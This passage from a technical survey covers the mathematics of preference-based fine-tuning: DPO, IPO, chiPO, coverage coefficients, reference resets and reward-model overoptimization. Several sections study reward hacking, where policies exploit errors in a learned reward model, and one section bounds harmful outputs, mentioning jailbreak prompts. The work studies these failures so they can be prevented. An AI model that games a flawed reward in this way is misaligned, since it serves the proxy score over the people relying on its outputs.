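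The argument shows which policies the loss permits, but training may not reach them. With the two contradictory labels, the gradients cancel at the starting point, so the policy stays at the reference. But in a neural network, responses share parameters, so an update on one pair also changes the probabilities of unlabelled responses. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to choose among three actions at each step, using a single preference between two sequences. DPO and two related losses all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the labelled sequences lost probability.

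Such movement can also be an improvement. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes three responses with features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in those features. The reference gives each response a probability of one third. Suppose the data contains only the first two responses and labellers prefer the second. Training shifts weight from the first feature to the second, and a shift of 1 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both labelled responses have lost probability to the third, which is the right outcome if quality increases with the second feature. If the second feature is length, the same update may only produce padding, and the data doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

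### When near-certain labels cancel β

A fixed reference can also fail to keep the policy close to it on the labelled pairs themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if labellers choose one response over another with probability p, the reward gap between them is log( p / (1 − p) ). At the optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the policy's margin (the difference in log-probability between the two responses) differs from the reference margin by this gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, the difference is 13.9 nats for p = 0.8 and 46 nats for p = 0.99. For p = 1 it is infinite, whatever the value of β. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 reduces the difference by a factor of ten, but a rise in p from 0.8 to 0.999999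 offsets that reduction.

Few real preferences are that certain, but small samples can make them look certain. If the true p is 0.8 and three people label the pair, all three choose the better answer 51% of the time, and the estimate of p is then 1. With one label per pair, the estimate is always 0 or 1. Hu and colleagues found that the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference in that case.

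Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also explain why classic RLHF may overfit less. When every label for a pair favors the same response, fitting those labels exactly requires an infinite reward gap. RLHF's separate reward model underfits, partly because developers regularize it, so the gap stays finite and the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference. DPO has no separate reward model and therefore lacks this protection.

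Their remedy is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO). In place of the Bradley-Terry reward, IPO maximizes the probability that the policy's response beats one from the source that wrote the data. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has something finite to balance. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = ( m − m_ref − 1/(2β) )²

IPO sets a target for the margin instead of increasing it without limit. With two responses, a uniform reference and labellers who always choose the first response, IPO's optimum gives that response a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it 1 in both cases. In a simulation with three responses, one label per pair and a consistent ordering, DPO put all its probability on the winner at every β tested, but IPO did not when β was large.

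IPO can still leave some probabilities undetermined, however. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that its optimum is unique if the data source and the reference cover the same responses. In their counterexample, the source never produces y₃, so IPO fixes only the ratio of y₁ to y₂, and y₃ can have any probability. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism of both DPO and IPO. They keep the ratio between two responses near the reference's ratio, but don't keep either response near its own reference probability.

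Even with full coverage, the outcome depends on how the responses were sampled as well as on the reference. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) treats IPO's optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference and the distribution that produced the responses, assuming that this distribution gives every response some probability. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.1 and the same reference and labellers, IPO raises C relative to B by 1.5 nats if the data source nearly always produces A, and by 2.3 nats if it nearly always produces C.

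### Coverage

Theorists measure how well a dataset represents a policy with a coverage coefficient. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference wrote the responses in the dataset and define the coefficient of a policy π as

C(π) = average of π(y) / π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π

The coefficient equals 1 for the reference itself and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference rarely produces. With the earlier reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, a policy that always answers A has a coefficient of 2, and one that always answers C has a coefficient of 5. If a policy always produces a string that has a one in a billion probability under the reference, its coefficient is a billion.

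The coefficient controls how far errors in a learned reward can grow. Let e(y) be the error on response y, and let ε be its root-mean-square size over the reference's responses, which is where the labels are. Then, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average of |e| under π = average of (π/π_ref) × |e| under π_ref ≤ √C(π) × ε

With ε = 0.1, the average error is at most 0.22 for the policy that always answers C. For the policy that always writes the rare string, the upper bound is about 3,200, which is uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 2.

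Under a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, a method will do nearly as well as any chosen target policy, given an amount of data that depends on that target's own coefficient. Under a guarantee based on all-policy coverage, the amount depends instead on the largest coefficient among all policies training could produce. In the example, competing with "always answer C" takes data in proportion to 5 under the first kind of guarantee and to a billion under the second. Huang and colleagues report, building on earlier proofs, that DPO has only the second kind, so the amount of data it needs grows with the worst-covered policy's coefficient, even when a good policy is well covered.

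Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs broad coverage, meaning that the policy-to-reference probability ratio stays below some constant for every policy and response. They also show how DPO can fail without this bound. Suppose the reference produces only y₁ and y₂, each with probability 0.5, and both are equally good. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.495 has an implicit reward that is wrong by only 0.001 at β = 0.1, so it fits the data almost perfectly. But the remaining 1% can go to y₃, which the reference never produces, and the KL divergence is then infinite.

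The divergence is infinite only because the reference gives y₃ a probability of exactly zero. If that probability were 10⁻³⁰, which is closer to how a language model behaves, the divergence would be only about 0.64 nats. This finite value makes the theorem's result less alarming, but it exposes a weakness in the KL penalty, because 1% of the policy's answers would still be a response that the reference would almost never write. Song and colleagues acknowledge the general problem. A policy can stay within 1 nat of the reference on average and still give 1% probability to a response whose probability under the reference is about e¹⁰⁰ times smaller.

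The theoretical result is better for online RLHF, where the KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples. If the learned rewards stay between −1 and 1, this penalty limits the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference to at most 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. The data then has to cover only policies within that distance. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same local coverage condition and notes that its constant never exceeds the global one. How much smaller the constant is depends on the case, and 20 nats is a large distance.

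More labels from the same source do not fix poor coverage of possible responses. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that even with an infinite dataset, DPO's convergence depends on which responses the data source generates. It considers a fixed dataset unlikely to provide enough coverage for the largest models.

Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy. (Yuan and colleagues' HyPO is an unrelated method that clips the reference margin.) The samples need no labels, but the policy has to generate them during training, which makes the method less convenient than DPO. In their summarization runs with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, adding the penalty reduced the KL divergence from 45 to 27 nats and slightly raised the win rate.

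### Why a KL penalty doesn't keep up with the error

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL divergence is the wrong measure of distance for this purpose. The possible reward error grows with the square root of C(π), but the KL divergence is an average of log(π/π_ref), so it cannot exceed log C(π). For the policy that always writes the one-in-a-billion string, the error could be 31,600 times ε, while the KL divergence is 20.7 nats, which gives a penalty of about 2 at β = 0.1.

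They show the consequences in an example with four possible answers and 1,000 labelled pairs. The reference gives a standard answer half the time, a poor answer almost half the time, and two rare answers, X and Y, 0.05% of the time each. The true rewards are 0.5 for the standard answer, 1 for X, and 0 for Y and the poor answer. The learner knows all this except whether X or Y is the good one. In about 13% of such datasets, neither X nor Y appears, so the data fits both possibilities equally well and the learner may pick the wrong one.

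If it does, DPO's policy at β = 0.05 gives Y 96% of the probability. The policy's average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference and 0.5 for always giving the standard answer. The standard answer's probability falls from 50% to 4% even though it won most of its comparisons, an example of likelihood displacement.

A larger β prevents this but also limits how far the model can shift toward the good answer. Huang and colleagues extend the example to two prompts and prove that no β works well on both. Even with the best β, DPO's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, where n is the number of pairs. At that rate, halving the shortfall can require going from 1,000 pairs to a million, whereas at a rate of 1/√n, 4,000 pairs would be enough.

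The example is deliberately harsh, since it allows two candidate reward functions and assumes that ties go to the wrong one. A real network that has seen neither X nor Y might rate both as mediocre, but it might also rate one highly because of some surface feature, in which case the example applies.

### The χPO correction

Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that grows as fast as C(π). The χ² divergence equals (C(π) − 1)/2, so penalizing it means subtracting a multiple of β × C(π) from the reward. The worst-case error minus the penalty is then roughly √C(π) × ε − βC(π). Because the penalty grows faster than the error, this difference never exceeds ε²/(4β), however large C(π) becomes. This is a form of pessimism, which means penalizing a policy in proportion to how poorly the data covers it.

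To get a loss like DPO's, they repeat its derivation with a general penalty. Let f be a convex function and let the penalty be β times the average of f(π/π_ref) over the reference's responses. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the condition that probabilities sum to 1, gives

r(y) = β f′( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels between two responses, as β log Z did in DPO. The KL divergence corresponds to f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z + 1, and this leads back to DPO. The χ² divergence corresponds to f(z) = (z − 1)²/2, whose derivative is z − 1. That derivative stays finite at z = 0, so the optimal policy can cut some responses to exactly zero, and there the equation fails. Adding the KL divergence back in keeps every probability above zero. The sum of the two derivatives is the link function

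φ(z) = z + log z

χPO is DPO with φ(π/π_ref) in place of log(π/π_ref), plus a clip that stops the reward gap for a pair from counting once it exceeds twice the reward range. For ratios well below 1 the logarithm dominates and χPO behaves like DPO. For large ratios the linear term dominates, so doubling a response's probability takes about twice the reward, whereas under DPO it takes a fixed extra amount.

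In the four-answer example, with the same wrong reward function and the same β of 0.05, χPO gives Y only 0.5% and the standard answer 99%. The linear term limits how far any ratio can rise. Suppose rewards span a range of 1. The ratio averages 1 over the reference's responses, so the lowest ratio and its φ are both at most 1. The highest φ, and therefore the highest ratio, is then at most 1 + 1/β. Under the KL penalty, the corresponding limit is exp(1/β). Huang and colleagues prove that both limits are tight up to constants.

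| β | Largest ratio under the KL penalty | Largest ratio under χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | about 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | about 485 million | 21 |
| 0.01 | about 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

Comparing the methods at equal β somewhat overstates χPO's advantage, because a developer could lower DPO's limit to 11 by raising β to 0.42. But the higher β also reduces how much DPO raises the probability of common responses. In the four-answer example, DPO at β = 0.42 raises the probability of the standard answer from 50% to 77%, while χPO at β = 0.1 raises it to 96% under the same limit.

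The main theorem says that, with high probability, χPO's average true reward falls short of any target policy's by at most a constant times

√( C log N / n ) + βC + log N / (βn)

where C is the target's coverage coefficient, n is the number of labelled pairs and N is the number of policies that training could produce. (This leaves out factors that depend on the size of the rewards.) The middle term is the cost of being too cautious and the last is the cost of overoptimization. No other policy's coefficient appears. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, but a default choice gives a slightly weaker guarantee for all targets at once.

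In their own tests on summarization, χPO degraded less than DPO at small β, as the theory predicts.

### Adding a supervised term

A simpler repair is to add a supervised term to DPO that rewards the policy for giving high probability to the reference's responses. Other researchers had proved single-policy guarantees for this combination, assuming that the set of possible policies or rewards is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members). Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption. Huang and colleagues use the two-prompt version of the same example to prove that without convexity the combination can fail, whatever the weight on the supervised term. The two candidate policies differ only in whether they favour X or Y. The reference produces X and Y equally often, so both policies get the same supervised score and the added term doesn't break the tie.

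This counterexample refutes a general guarantee, but it is weak evidence against using the supervised term. It allows only two candidate policies, both far from the reference, so the supervised term cannot lead to a closer one. A real network could learn a policy closer to the reference, and would do so if the supervised term were weighted heavily enough.

### What the guarantee assumes

χPO's theorem needs the reference to have written the labelled responses, a condition that current practice often breaks. The theorem also needs the set of possible policies to include the optimal one, and the size of the rewards enters exponentially, through a factor of e²ᴿ for a reward range R. That is 7 for a range of 1 and 22,000 for a range of 5. Huang and colleagues note that every earlier analysis based on the Bradley-Terry model has the same factor.

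The most important assumption here is that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range on all responses, labelled or not. This caps the policy-to-reference ratio for every policy under consideration, which rules out the null-space problem by assumption. The χPO loss depends only on labelled pairs. With the two contradictory labels, (0.005, 0.005, 0.99) minimizes it just as well as (0.5, 0.5, 0) does. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is mild, since any set of bounded reward functions yields a set of policies that satisfies it. But a developer trains a transformer's weights directly, and nothing confines the resulting policy to such a set. The clip in the loss acts only on labelled pairs, so it doesn't enforce the bound on other responses.

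Hu and colleagues' result on single labels covers every DPO loss built from another divergence of this type, including χPO without its clip. One label per pair would then drive the rejected response's probability to zero at any β. This does not contradict the theorem, which requires n to be large relative to log N. When n is that large, labels on similar prompts act like repeated labels on one prompt. A network that can memorize each pair separately does not meet this requirement.

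Both DPO and χPO also assume that preferences come from a reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how far preferences depart from that assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, log-odds add up. If A beats B 73% of the time (log-odds of 1) and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time (log-odds of 2). If A beats C only 73% of the time, the three responses still have a consistent order, but no reward function fits all three percentages. Wills and colleagues define a measure called triangle-curl, which sums the log-odds around each triangle of responses and averages the squares of those sums. They prove that it is zero exactly when a reward function exists.

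They then split DPO's error into a part due to this misfit, a part due to limited model capacity and a part due to finite data. A larger network reduces only the second part, and more labels reduce only the third. Removing the reference would not reduce the first, because SimPO and CPO, which have no reference, also score each response separately and compare the scores. Even a small total error guarantees little about the policy. If the loss is within 0.02 nats of the best possible, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs is guaranteed only to be within 20 percentage points of the best possible. That guarantee applies to pairs like those in the data, and accuracy can improve while both responses in a pair lose probability.

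Single-policy guarantees are impossible when preferences don't come from a reward function. Huang and colleagues construct two preference patterns that no algorithm can tell apart using data from the reference, however many labels it collects, even though the data covers the ideal policy for each pattern well. Their multi-round version of χPO handles general preferences, but it requires the data to cover the best policy and, for every possible policy, others that do well against it.

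### What a ratio bound would mean for safety

A cap on the policy-to-reference ratio would be valuable for safety because it limits harm without anyone having to define harm in advance. Let h(y) be any measure of harm that is never negative, and suppose π(y) ≤ M × π_ref(y) for every response. Then

average harm of π = Σ π(y) h(y)
≤ M × Σ π_ref(y) h(y) = M × average harm of the reference

If the reference gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, a policy with M = 11 does so at most 11 times as often, or 0.11% of the time. With M = 22,000, the limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. A limit on the KL divergence is much weaker than a small M. A policy within 1 nat of the same reference could give the dangerous answer about 15% of the time.

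The bound limits harmful answers only if the reference rarely gives them. If the reference gives a harmful answer to 10% of attempts at a jailbreak prompt, M = 11 allows the policy to do so every time. The bound therefore offers little protection when the reference is an SFT model that has had no safety training or that complies when pressed.

DPO as trained does not give a useful M. The cap of 22,000 applies to the exact optimum at β = 0.1 with rewards in a range of 1, and it is too large to help unless the reference produces harmful responses extremely rarely. With one label per pair, the loss has no finite optimum from which to derive a cap. The loss also doesn't constrain the ratio on unlabelled responses, which include most of the harmful ones. χPO's cap of 11 is small enough to matter, but it also applies to an exact optimum with bounded rewards, and training on labelled pairs cannot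 confirm that a real policy stays within it on other responses.

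## What theory says about updating the reference during training

The simplest reference update is a reset, which copies the policy's current weights into the reference. The KL penalty then measures the policy's distance from the new reference, and the original model no longer appears in the objective.

### Repeated resets act like a smaller β

Suppose each round of training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective and the reward stays the same. From the original model π₀, the first round gives a policy π₁ proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). The second round starts from π₁ and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds,

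π_K(y) = π₀(y) exp( K r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimum of a single round from the original model with β/K in place of β. Zhang and Zhang (2026) state the result in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*.

In the example with responses A, B and C, four rounds at β = 1 therefore end at the optimum for β = 0.25, which gives C 97% of the probability. The KL divergence of each new policy from its reference is 0.32, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.02 nats. These steps add up to 0.59 nats, but the final policy is 1.47 nats from the original model. A developer who tracked only the KL divergence from the current reference would see it shrink even as the policy moved further from the original model.

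*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) shows that with a fixed reference, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most the gain in average reward divided by β. For a gain of 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. If the reference is updated after each round, the limit rises to 100 nats after ten exact rounds. Caps on the policy-to-reference ratio also multiply across rounds, so if each round keeps the ratio below 11, three rounds keep it only below 1,331. A dangerous answer that the original model gives once in 10,000 attempts could then appear in 13% of attempts, compared with 0.11% after one round.

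Suppose DPO trains on a pair of answers with many labels, 75% of which favour the first answer. The log-odds of the labels are log 3 = 1.10, so at β = 0.1 the optimal policy margin is 10.99 nats above the reference margin. Training therefore multiplies the reference's odds between the two answers by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. With a fixed reference, training stops there because the gradients from the opposing labels cancel. Resetting the reference to the current policy makes the two margins equal again, so training on the same labels raises the policy margin by another 10.99 nats. If the original model gave both answers equal probability, the odds reach about 59,000 to 1 after one round and 3.5 billion to 1 after two, although labellers still favour the first answer by only 3 to 1.

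With one label per pair, DPO has no finite optimum, so the β/K rule does not apply. In this case, a reset restores each pair's weight in the gradient to one half. In the earlier example of premature satisfaction, the weight had fallen to 0.27 while the policy still preferred the worse answer. A reset would speed up learning on that pair, but also on pairs with wrong labels.

### Small steps from a moving centre

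Optimization theorists call this procedure mirror descent. Ordinary gradient descent follows the slope at the current point, with a penalty on the squared distance moved. Mirror descent replaces the squared distance with a measure that suits the problem. For probabilities this is usually the KL divergence, since adding 0.01 barely changes a response with probability 0.5 but makes one with probability 0.0001 about 100 times as likely. One mirror descent step on average reward is exactly one round of KL-penalized training with the current policy as the reference.

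Trust-region methods also limit each step. They use an approximation of the objective that may be inaccurate far from the current policy, so they keep each update within a region around that policy, then set a new region around the updated one. Because the region moves with the policy, it doesn't limit how far the policy can end up from where it started.

In online training, the policy also generates new responses after each update. In *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate the loss from sampling responses only once, from the original reference. If the optimal policy gives the stored responses a total probability of q, the best policy restricted to them falls short of the optimum on the penalized objective by β log(1/q). With β = 0.1 and q = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.46. More training on the stored responses can't reduce it,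 but sampling from an improved policy can, because that policy produces good responses more often.

Real rounds usually stop well short of the optimum. When answers are either right or wrong, a round that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). Zhang and Zhang trained at β = 0.01, where this factor is e¹⁰⁰, so one such round would leave almost nothing for a second to improve. Yet their method averaged 33% on mathematics benchmarks with a fixed reference and 47% with regular resets. The position of the optimum can hardly explain that gap, so the cause must be how training approaches it. Their guarantee for imperfect rounds does not settle the question, because it requires a β of the same order as the response length in tokens, and its allowance for fitting error grows with the square of the number of rounds.

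### Coverage collapse under a fixed penalty

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, a different paper from the one that introduced χPO. They define a policy's response coverage as

average over prompts of 1 / (probability that the policy gives a best response)

For a single prompt, this is the expected number of attempts to get a best response, so lower values are better. In the three-response example, the reference gives C a probability of 0.2, so its response coverage is 5. (The coverage coefficient for offline data instead compares a policy with the source of the dataset.) Hard prompts dominate the average across prompts. If a model gives a best response half the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another, its coverage is (2 + 100)/2 = 51.

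If a model has good coverage, a simple way to find a best response is to sample several and keep the one with the highest reward. With N samples, the probability of failure is at most the coverage divided by N. Huang and colleagues ask whether training can be similarly efficient. They call an algorithm coverage-preserving if the number of samples and gradient steps it needs grows only polynomially with the starting model's coverage and with 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall from the highest possible average reward.

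REINFORCE, the basic method behind PPO, fails this test. It samples responses from the policy and raises the probability of each in proportion to its reward. The counterexample has a single prompt. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6, so the starting coverage is 6. A near-best response has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a starting probability of 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless responses split the remaining probability of 1/2.

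If ε = 0.01, the near-best reward is 0.97 and the starting average is 0.49. REINFORCE changes each response's score (the number that softmax turns into a probability) in proportion to the response's probability times its reward minus the average reward. This is 1/6 × 0.51 = 0.085 for the best response and 1/3 × 0.48 = 0.16 for the near-best one. The near-best response gains faster because it started out more common, and its growing lead reinforces this advantage. Once it holds most of the probability, the best response becomes rarer even though average reward is still rising. As the best response becomes rarer, its updates shrink and training stalls.

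Huang and colleagues prove that this happens at any β, including zero, and at any learning rate up to 0.2, even with exact gradients. Coverage first worsens to roughly exp( 1/(4√ε) ), and the number of steps needed to get within ε of the maximum and stay there grows at least as fast. With their constants, ε = 0.0001 gives coverage above 10 billion and requires at least 57 billion steps.

At an ordinary accuracy such as ε = 0.01, the same constants do not guarantee any collapse. A policy stuck on the near-best response is also only 3ε short of the maximum, so the theorem concerns only the last small part of the improvement.

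The KL penalty to the starting model has to be weak, so it doesn't prevent the collapse. Finishing within ε of the maximum in this example requires β to be at most about 2.2ε, or 0.022 at ε = 0.01. At that strength, a tenfold fall in the best response's probability adds only 0.05 to its penalized reward, while the reward differences that drive early training are about 0.5. The penalty has a substantial effect only after coverage is exponentially worse. A larger β would take effect sooner, but its optimum would be too close to the starting model to reach the target.

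### How resets allow a strong penalty

With resets, β no longer has to be small for the policy to end up far from the starting model. Huang and colleagues build on this in Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). Each round takes the current policy as the reference, sets the target proportional to that policy times exp(r/β), and trains until the policy is close to the target. If every round is exact, the shortfall after T rounds is at most

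β × log(coverage of the starting model) / T

Coverage also improves in every round, because the target raises the probability of the best responses by the largest factor. A typical β is now of the same order as the rewards, which keeps the target close to the reference and makes each round easy to solve.

Their main theorem allows for inexact rounds. If each new policy is close enough to its target in KL divergence, the rate stays roughly the same, and on most prompts every policy is guaranteed to give a best response at least half as often as the starting model did. The accuracy condition is strict. With a starting coverage of 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each solved to within about 6 billionths of a nat, and the guarantee about best responses then holds for at least 80% of prompts. In practice, by contrast, people commonly take one to four gradient steps on each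 batch.

A small simulation suggests that much less accuracy can be enough. It used exact gradients and rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the two good responses.

| Method | β | Steps to an average reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | 0.04 | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 1.28 | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 1.28 | 520 |

The shorter rounds came less close to their targets, yet they reached the goal soonest.

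The theorem applies to any sequence of policies that meets the accuracy condition. Huang and colleagues count the samples and gradient steps needed to meet it for softmax-linear policies, in which a fixed set of features describes each complete response and training adjusts only their weights. They also assume that the reward is linear in the same features. Under these assumptions, a version of PPO with resets needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies the bound by eight. They prove similar results for squared-loss methods, including the kind used to train the Kimi models. They present the linear case as a simplified model; a transformer's features change as it trains.

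They also argue that online DPO is prone to collapse if it samples fresh pairs but keeps the original reference, because it has the same optimum as the fixed-reference objective. This is plausible but unproven, because the lower bound describes the path REINFORCE takes to the optimum, and another loss with the same optimum can take a different path.

### When the reward is wrong

All of these guarantees assume a bounded reward that correctly identifies the best responses, and they cover algorithms that score fresh samples from the current policy. An automatic check of a mathematical answer comes close to providing such a reward, but a reward model learned from preferences does not. An algorithm that efficiently reaches the learned model's optimum may therefore cause the harm that the reference was supposed to prevent.

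In the earlier overoptimization example, where the reward model overrates C, one exact round at β = 1 improves average true quality, but a second lowers it below the original model's. Resets could also do harm in the REINFORCE counterexample. If the response with a reward of 1 is really an exploit, a policy that stalls on the near-best response avoids it, and resets would remove that accidental protection.

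Experiments with flawed rewards have nevertheless found a benefit that the β/K rule does not predict. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) treated a large reward model as the truth, trained a smaller one on its labels, and then trained summarization policies against the smaller model. After 1,200 steps, a run at β = 0.3 with resets every 200 steps reached about the same reward under the smaller model as a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06, roughly as the rule predicts for five rounds. But the run with resets had a clearly higher reward under the large model. The gap closed only partly when they kept the original reference and lowered β in each round to give the same optimum as with resets.

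Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to the path the policy takes during training. Within each round, the learned reward rose quickly and then levelled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's own summaries. They argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the learned reward, that long rounds move the policy towards flatter regions, and that resetting the reference then keeps the policy near there.

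Their supporting proof assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes gradually between similar responses, neither of which fits text well. It also does not rule out a region that is flat but wrong. A reward model that steadily overrates longer answers could produce one, since the error would have no sharp peak to avoid. On a second task, general instruction-following, resets beat a fixed reference at only one of three model sizes. Resets also made little difference to DPO on summarization. The paper suggests this may be because DPO has no separate reward model whose peaks could be exploited.

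### Fixed pairs and the curvature argument

TR-DPO resets the reference but keeps training on the same preference pairs, so most of the online theory does not apply to it. It collects no fresh samples that could improve coverage or reveal errors. If probability has already shifted to unlabelled responses, a reset makes that shift part of the new reference. Each reset also moves the reference further from the model that generated the data.

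The case for TR-DPO rests on a separate argument by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. It concerns the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the policy's weights change. Let s = β(m_ref − m). The second derivative of the DPO loss for one pair is

σ(s) × (second derivative of s) + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) × (gradient of s)(gradient of s)ᵀ

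At the start of training, s is 0, so the two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25. With β = 0.1, once the policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 30 nats, s is −3 and both coefficients are below 0.05, so the loss surface is nearly flat.

Gorbatovski and colleagues connect this to likelihood displacement. They hypothesize that if training begins by lowering the probability of both responses in a pair, the flattening makes that decline hard to reverse, and probability keeps moving to responses outside the data. Resetting the reference returns s to zero and restores the curvature. They tested this directly on the small decision problem that Rafailov and colleagues had used to show probability moving outside the data. Over 100 runs, standard DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while TR-DPO reduced the probability of those sequences and raised that of the preferred ones.

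The test shows that resets can help but does not isolate curvature as the reason. The factor σ(s) that flattens the surface also shrinks the gradient, so the decline slows too. After a reset, the update for a single pair is larger but points in the same direction, so if it was lowering the preferred response's probability, the reset alone doesn't reverse that. Resets also change the relative weights of different pairs, which might explain the result equally well. IPO is another problem for the curvature argument. Its squared loss has the same curvature in the margin everywhere, yet Gorbatovski and colleagues report that reference updates improved IPO as well.

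They also use a soft update, which after every step sets the reference's weights to α times the policy's plus 1 − α times the old reference's. They set α to 0.6 in the decision problem. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps, or about two thirds of a step. The two margins therefore stay almost equal, so every pair keeps a weight close to one half. At this setting the reference neither slows learning on pairs the policy has already separated nor ties the policy to the SFT model, so any limit on how far the policy moves has to come from the learning rate and the length of the run.

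### Games in which the reference has to move

Some methods define the problem itself in terms of a reference that changes during training. When labellers' preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), no single answer is best. A natural goal is then a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the cycle is symmetrical, this policy gives each answer a probability of one third. Algorithms that look for such a policy usually train it against versions of itself, so the opponent changes as the policy does.

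Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) applies the idea to ordinary example answers (Alami, Abubaker et al., 2024, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*). In each round, a human-written answer is the preferred response, an answer from the previous version of the model is the rejected one, and the trainer minimizes the DPO loss with that previous version as the reference. If the model's answers ever matched the human ones in distribution, preferred and rejected responses would be statistically identical and the loss would stop changing the policy. Resets under a fixed reward have no such stopping point, because the same reward pushes the policy in the same direction every round.

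SPIN can be unstable from round to round, so Alami and colleagues add a second KL penalty towards the original model. They give the penalty towards the previous version a weight of α and the one towards the original a weight of 1 − α. Up to a constant, the two together equal a single penalty towards a reference proportional to

(previous version)^α × (original model)^(1 − α)

Nash-MD, a mirror descent method for finding equilibria, uses the same kind of geometric mixture.

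The mixture also limits total drift when the reward is fixed. Let c be the factor that multiplies the reward in the exponent, so that the policy is proportional to π₀ exp(c × r). Each exact round replaces c with αc + 1/β, so c approaches 1/(β(1 − α)). Repeating rounds indefinitely with α = 0.9 therefore leads to the same policy as one round from the original model at β/10. For the pair that labellers prefer 75% of the time, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the odds level off at about 3.5 billion to 1. Full resets reach those odds after two rounds and keep increasing them.

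## Experiments with a fixed reference: quality against distance

Researchers test whether a fixed reference prevents overoptimization by training policies to different distances from the reference and having an independent judge rate their answers. Quality usually rises with distance and then falls. The practical questions are whether the KL penalty stops training near the peak and whether it improves quality at a given distance.

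### The gold-reward experiment

Human ratings cost too much for the hundreds of measurements such curves need. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a proxy with PPO, tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

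The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constants α and β are fitted to the curve, and this β is not the KL coefficient. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β). Whatever the constants, a policy that follows this law has lost its whole gain once its KL divergence reaches e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a KL divergence of about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148. Larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their curves had higher peaks at greater distances.

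Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, which they compare to early stopping. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to hyperparameters, and Lambert disagrees with it, saying that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given distance. If Gao and colleagues are right, a reference in RLHF helps a developer choose how far the policy moves but does not improve the gold score at that distance.

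### Pythia models on Reddit summaries

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not certain to show the same decline. In their 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues looked for the decline with DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − β(m − m_ref)), so a pair contributes no gradient once the policy's margin, m, exceeds the reference's, m_ref, by 1/β. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with each loss at seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations.

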